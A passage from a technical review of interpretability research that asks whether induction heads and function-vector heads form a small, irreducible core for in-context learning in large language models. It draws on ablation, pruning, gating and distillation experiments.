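Function-vector scores showed no clear trend with model size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in Llama 2 7B, although removing function-vector heads hurt Llama 2 more than removing induction heads did. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function-vector heads are stronger in models whose heads produce long vectors relative to the model's size. By that reasoning, they should be weak in OPT-66B, which is much larger than Llama 2 7B but has heads that use vectors of the same length, 128.

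Todd and colleagues' results for Llama 2 70B make this less of a concern, because 100 heads with small individual effects together recovered most of the model's few-shot ability. Large models may spread the function over more heads, in which case a 2% cutoff could miss many of them.

Computing function-vector scores for OPT-66B would allow a direct test of whether function vectors explain the overlap. With 26 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts for each, this would take about 3 million runs of the model, although Adler and colleagues' single-pass method might be a substitute that needs less compute. Researchers could then look only at the induction heads with low function-vector scores. If about 30% of these remained after 70% of all heads were removed, the overlap would probably come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. If far more remained, even compared with other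 heads in the same layers, function vectors could not fully explain the overlap.

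## Whether a small set of heads is enough

Induction heads and function-vector heads both contribute to in-context learning, and few heads rank at the top for both. Showing that the two kinds together are the irreducible core of in-context learning would require showing that a model needs these heads and no others. Most experiments on these heads test only whether the model needs them.

### Necessity and sufficiency

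Let $H$ be the set of all heads in a model, and let $a(K)$ be the model's accuracy when only the heads in $K$ work. A set $S$ is necessary if accuracy drops when a researcher removes it, and sufficient if accuracy holds up when the researcher removes all the other heads:

$$\text{necessary: } a(H \setminus S) \ll a(H), \qquad \text{sufficient: } a(S) \approx a(H).$$

An irreducible core is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any one head.

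Suppose a model solves a task whenever head P works together with either Q or R. Then P and Q form an irreducible core, and so do P and R. Removing only Q or only R does no harm, so an experimenter who removes heads one at a time finds only P, which cannot do the task by itself.

Crosbie and Shutova's ablations tested whether heads are necessary, as did Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion and the later version by Kapl and colleagues. Function vectors look more like evidence that a small set is sufficient, since the outputs of 100 heads restore most of Llama 2 70B's few-shot ability on simple tasks, but only in an otherwise intact model. The pruning of OPT-66B did test whether the remaining heads were sufficient, but it kept a large set of them.

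### The difference in size

Researchers usually count the top 2% of heads as induction heads and another 2% as function-vector heads. In OPT-66B, that would be at most 184 heads. Bansal and colleagues could remove about 70% of the model's heads, leaving 1,382, before accuracy fell much. Even if the remaining heads included all 184, about 1,200 would belong to neither group.

Neither number is a measured minimum. The 2% cutoff is a convention, and a looser one would include more of the heads that survived pruning, but also heads that barely perform the function. The 30% may be too high because the pruning method was simple. A direct test would keep the 184 heads and zero the other 4,424, but no one appears to have published one for a model with tens of billions of parameters.

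Taken literally, though, the claim fails even without that test, because an induction head depends on other heads.

### Heads that feed induction heads

An induction head needs at least a previous-token head in an earlier layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a transformer with only one head of each kind and no feed-forward networks, and the model learned to look up an item's label among earlier item-label pairs.

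Large models seem to use more elaborate versions of this arrangement. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tests Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on sequences in which the current token does not determine the next one. In a simple case, the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" appear in random order. Because c is followed by a in the second chunk and by b in the third, an induction head has to find an earlier c from the same kind of chunk.

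Some induction heads in the later layers learned to do this over the course of a sequence. When the researchers zeroed all the induction heads, the two smaller models' performance fell to chance, and the largest model's dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

To find out where the induction heads got their information, Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk had the same type as the one before. They called heads with informative outputs context-matching heads. Zeroing every head whose classifier was more than 85% accurate sharply reduced the models' accuracy and made the induction heads attend to the right tokens less often. Zeroing random heads again had much less effect.

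One experiment removed a single context-matching head, which always attended one token back, from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it could almost never select the ones from the right kind of chunk. Other heads presumably still supplied the information about which token came before which.

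The standard scores would miss a previous-token head. Its attention pattern gives it a low prefix-matching score, and the function-vector test measures effects only at the last token, while much of this head's effect occurs at earlier tokens. A set of the top heads by both scores would therefore leave out heads that others in the set depend on.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, also finds that induction depends on more than the induction heads themselves. The map estimates from a model's weights alone how well one component can pass information to another. If $W$ is the matrix with which the first component writes to the residual stream and $R$ is the matrix with which the second reads from it, their coupling is

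$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert},$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high value means that the second component reads strongly from the directions in which the first writes.

Grouping heads by coupling produced a community that contained all five known induction heads of one model and many other heads. Removing this community eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from the prompt. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting two dimensions of the residual stream eliminated 82 to 96% of induction. Wang found these two dimensions by pooling the couplings of all heads, and they may be a channel that many heads share. If so, the critical part of the mechanism is this very small channel rather than a set of heads.

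### Feed-forward networks

A core made only of attention heads also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which OPT-66B depends on more than on most of its heads. Bansal and colleagues pruned the 64 networks in order of their oracle scores (the accuracy lost without each one), lowest first. Without examples in the prompt, average accuracy held steady until about 20% of the networks (13 networks with 8.5 billion parameters) were removed. With one or five examples, it fell sharply after 10% were removed.

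If few-shot learning depended on attention alone, removing feed-forward networks should not hurt accuracy more when examples are added. But the scores for single networks are noisy. On two of the tasks, WSC and MultiRC, removing one network could raise or lower accuracy by as much as 20 points.

When Bansal and colleagues removed 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward networks together, average zero-shot accuracy fell by 5 points. With five examples in the prompt, removing 60% of the heads and 20% of the networks lowered average accuracy by 4 points. Even the larger cut left about 42 billion of the model's 66 billion parameters.

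Feed-forward networks can matter even for plain copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) separately zeroed the strongest induction head and the feed-forward network in the same layer of several small models. In Pythia-70M, zeroing the head lowered a measure of copying by 1.41, while zeroing the network lowered it by 2.16.

The comparison is uneven because a feed-forward network in that model has 16 times as many parameters as a single head. Pythia-70M was also not one of the three models in which removing the head had a significantly larger effect than removing random heads. The two-head transformer described above learned to look up labels without any feed-forward networks, so Saldaña Ulloa shows only that models trained with these networks come to rely on them.

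An older result seems to favour a small core. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned individual weights, instead of whole heads, in OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They looked for the largest share of weights they could remove while losing no more than 5% of the original accuracy:

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | 30% |
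| Answering trivia questions with a supporting passage | 50% |
| Following a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training | 70% |
| Learning an artificial classification rule from examples | 60% |

The ability to use the context thus outlasted the ability to recall facts. The 40% of weights that remained on the last task still number in the billions, although Jin and colleagues write that a "remarkably small set of weights" is responsible for in-context learning. Their method removed some weights from every layer instead of removing whole heads, so the result does not show how few heads are enough. OPT-66B relies more on feed-forward networks when given examples, but this does not contradict Jin and colleagues' result, because most of the OPT-66B tasks require knowledge as well as use of the context.

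### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Some experiments come closer to keeping only a few heads. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers MMLU exam questions, which each list four options labelled A to D. A "gather" head collects the content of each option at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an "aggregate" head attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and retrieves the letter of the best option. Lieberum and colleagues had earlier described similar heads in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, so the mechanism is not limited to small models.

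Bick and colleagues removed as many layers from the end of the model as they could before its MMLU score collapsed, which left 18 of the 32 layers. In the last two remaining layers, they zeroed every head except one gather head and one aggregate head. The model still scored 66.3%, close to the full model's 68.1%. When they removed either head, or both, the score fell to between 24 and 26%, which is no better than guessing.

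These two heads were enough only within their own layers. The 16 layers below kept all 512 of their heads, so the stripped model still had half of the original 1,024 heads and the feed-forward networks of the layers it kept.

The same heads were much less critical in the full model. Bick and colleagues gave it a list of 20 words, each paired with a number, and asked for the number paired with one of the words. The intact model was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. A head can therefore be indispensable in a stripped model but only helpful in the full one, where other heads can compensate for its loss.

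Disabling more of these retrieval heads in the full model did serious damage:

| Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | SWDE (finding facts on web pages) | Six knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 27.3% | 90.8% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 21.7% | 87.3% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 9.4% | 79.5% | 64.8% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 7.8% | 74.0% | 64.4% |

Twenty heads are about 2% of the model, which is the usual size of a group of induction or function-vector heads. They may well be different heads, because an aggregate head attends to the end of an entry rather than to the token an induction head would attend to.

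The effect of disabling these heads also depends on how a question is asked. On the ARC Challenge science questions, disabling 20 heads lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers. When they asked the same questions in a chat and the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 49.3%. The 14 tasks used for OPT-66B include all six knowledge tasks, one of which is ARC Challenge scored by answer probabilities. The heads left after pruning OPT-66B may therefore not include all those it would need for tasks that depend more on retrieval.

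### Keeping about a hundred heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports what seems to be the closest test so far of whether a chosen set of heads can perform in-context learning by itself. The experiment kept 91 heads of a Qwen model and measured the margin by which the model favoured the right label. On prompts with rare labels, the results were:

| Heads kept | Margin | Share of the intact model's margin |
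|---|---|---|
| All | 1.13 | 100% |
| The 91 chosen heads | 0.73 | 65% |
| A random set | 0.38 | 34% |
| None | 0.41 | 36% |

At least some of the tests removed heads only at the query, so the heads could still process the examples at earlier positions. This would explain the margin of 0.41 with no heads kept, since a model without any attention could not read the examples. The 36% is therefore the floor, and the 91 heads recovered a little under half of what the model lost without any heads at the query (0.32 of 0.72).

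With symbols as labels, the 91 heads did about as well as the full model. In two other models, 107 and 111 heads were enough to reproduce the behaviour. The researchers had first screened several hundred additional heads in each of these two models and found 12 in one and 17 in the other with a clear effect on their own.

These sets are larger than the strong claim allows. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% of each kind would add up to about 40. The rest of the Qwen result also counts against any short list, because much of the shortfall came from the first 20 layers, where about 600 heads each contributed a few thousandths of a nat. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* concludes that this contribution has no nameable parts. If that is typical, in-context learning depends on a limited number of strong heads and many weak ones, with no cutoff that separates the necessary heads from the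 rest.

### Models with ten attention heads

A much smaller number of attention heads can be enough if something else replaces the others. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, kept a few attention heads in two small models and turned the rest into recurrent heads. A recurrent head cannot look back at earlier tokens. It carries a summary $s_t$ of fixed size through the text and updates it with each new token $x_t$:

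$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the head's output, and the model learns how to set the matrices. Because the summary has a fixed size, the head is poor at recovering exact details from far back in the sequence.

To choose which heads to keep, the researchers zeroed each one in turn and measured the model's accuracy at looking up values in a list. They then trained the hybrid to imitate the original model. Its average score, as a percentage of the original's, was:

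| Attention heads kept | Llama-3.2-1B, retrieval | Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-1.5B, retrieval | Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% | 101.4% | 52.1% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 100.1% | 90.4% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 101.3% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 101.9% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| All | 98.2% | 103.0% | 99.3% | 100.5% |

Ten heads are 2% of the 512 in the Llama model and 3% of the 336 in the Qwen model. The retrieval average somewhat overstates the benefit of keeping them, because one of its five tasks is the list lookup that the researchers used to choose the heads. Without that task, keeping ten heads in the Llama model raises the average from 66% to 93% of the original model's. The gain is smaller on MMLU, where the Llama hybrid scored 39.2% with no attention heads and 42.1% with ten, compared with 46.0% for the original model.

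The recurrent heads that replaced the other 98% of attention heads still move information between tokens. When Bick and colleagues kept 20 attention heads but reduced the size of each recurrent head's summary from 64 to 4, the Llama model's retrieval average fell from 95.8 to 81.0%. The model also kept its feed-forward networks, and all of its parts could adapt during training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work with very little attention, but not that a trained transformer would keep working if someone deleted 98% of its heads.

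The knowledge columns cover the same six tasks from OPT-66B's pruning study. The hybrids did as well as the original models on these tasks even with no attention heads. Many of the heads that OPT-66B needed for such tasks may therefore do simple work that a recurrent head could take over, such as carrying nearby words forward. That would help explain why so many of the heads that survived pruning are neither induction heads nor function-vector heads. But both hybrids have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and Bick and colleagues say it is unclear whether so few attention heads would be enough in a larger model.

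### More than one sufficient set

Removing a head changes the residual stream that later heads receive, and some of them may partly compensate for the loss. Doan and colleagues suspect this happens in Llama-3.1-8B when induction heads are removed on tasks with semantic repetition. A sufficient set of heads need not be unique, because other heads can replace some of its members.

The gating experiments by Nam and colleagues suggest how large such sets are. Under slight pressure to shut, the gates of 25.6% of the heads stayed at least half open for grammar, 27.4% for common-sense questions and 52.6% for mathematics. The first two figures are close to the 30% that OPT-66B needed, though the models in the gating experiments have at most 8 billion parameters and the method is entirely different. Stronger pressure might have shut more gates, so these figures aren't minimums either.

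The ten runs kept different sets of heads, but the sets overlapped more than chance would predict. If each run had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have appeared in at least one run and practically none in all ten. For grammar, the actual figures were about 70% and 1%. Some heads are evidently much easier to replace than others. The 1% kept in every run is the closest these results come to a unique core, but it is far too small to do the task alone, since each run kept about 25 times as many heads.

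Nam and colleagues also checked whether function-vector heads belong to these sets. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads with unusually large indirect effects on six word tasks were much more likely than other heads to keep an open gate in at least one of ten runs. This suggests that function-vector heads play a role in some sufficient sets, though not necessarily in all of them.

In a final experiment, Nam and colleagues trained gates to make the same model fail at five of the word tasks when the prompt gave examples, but succeed when it gave a written instruction. They then tested the model on the sixth task. Its accuracy with examples fell to zero, while its accuracy with an instruction usually stayed well above zero and was often close to normal. Training the gates to do the opposite also mostly worked. On the task of turning singular words into plurals, for example, accuracy with an instruction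 fell from 98% to zero, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%.

The separation was incomplete, since accuracy on the same plural task with an instruction fell from 98% to 21% when the gates blocked examples instead. Some heads therefore probably serve both purposes. But in-context learning includes both following instructions and learning from examples, and a set of heads that is enough for one may not be enough for the other. The evidence that induction heads and function-vector heads are important comes almost entirely from experiments with examples.
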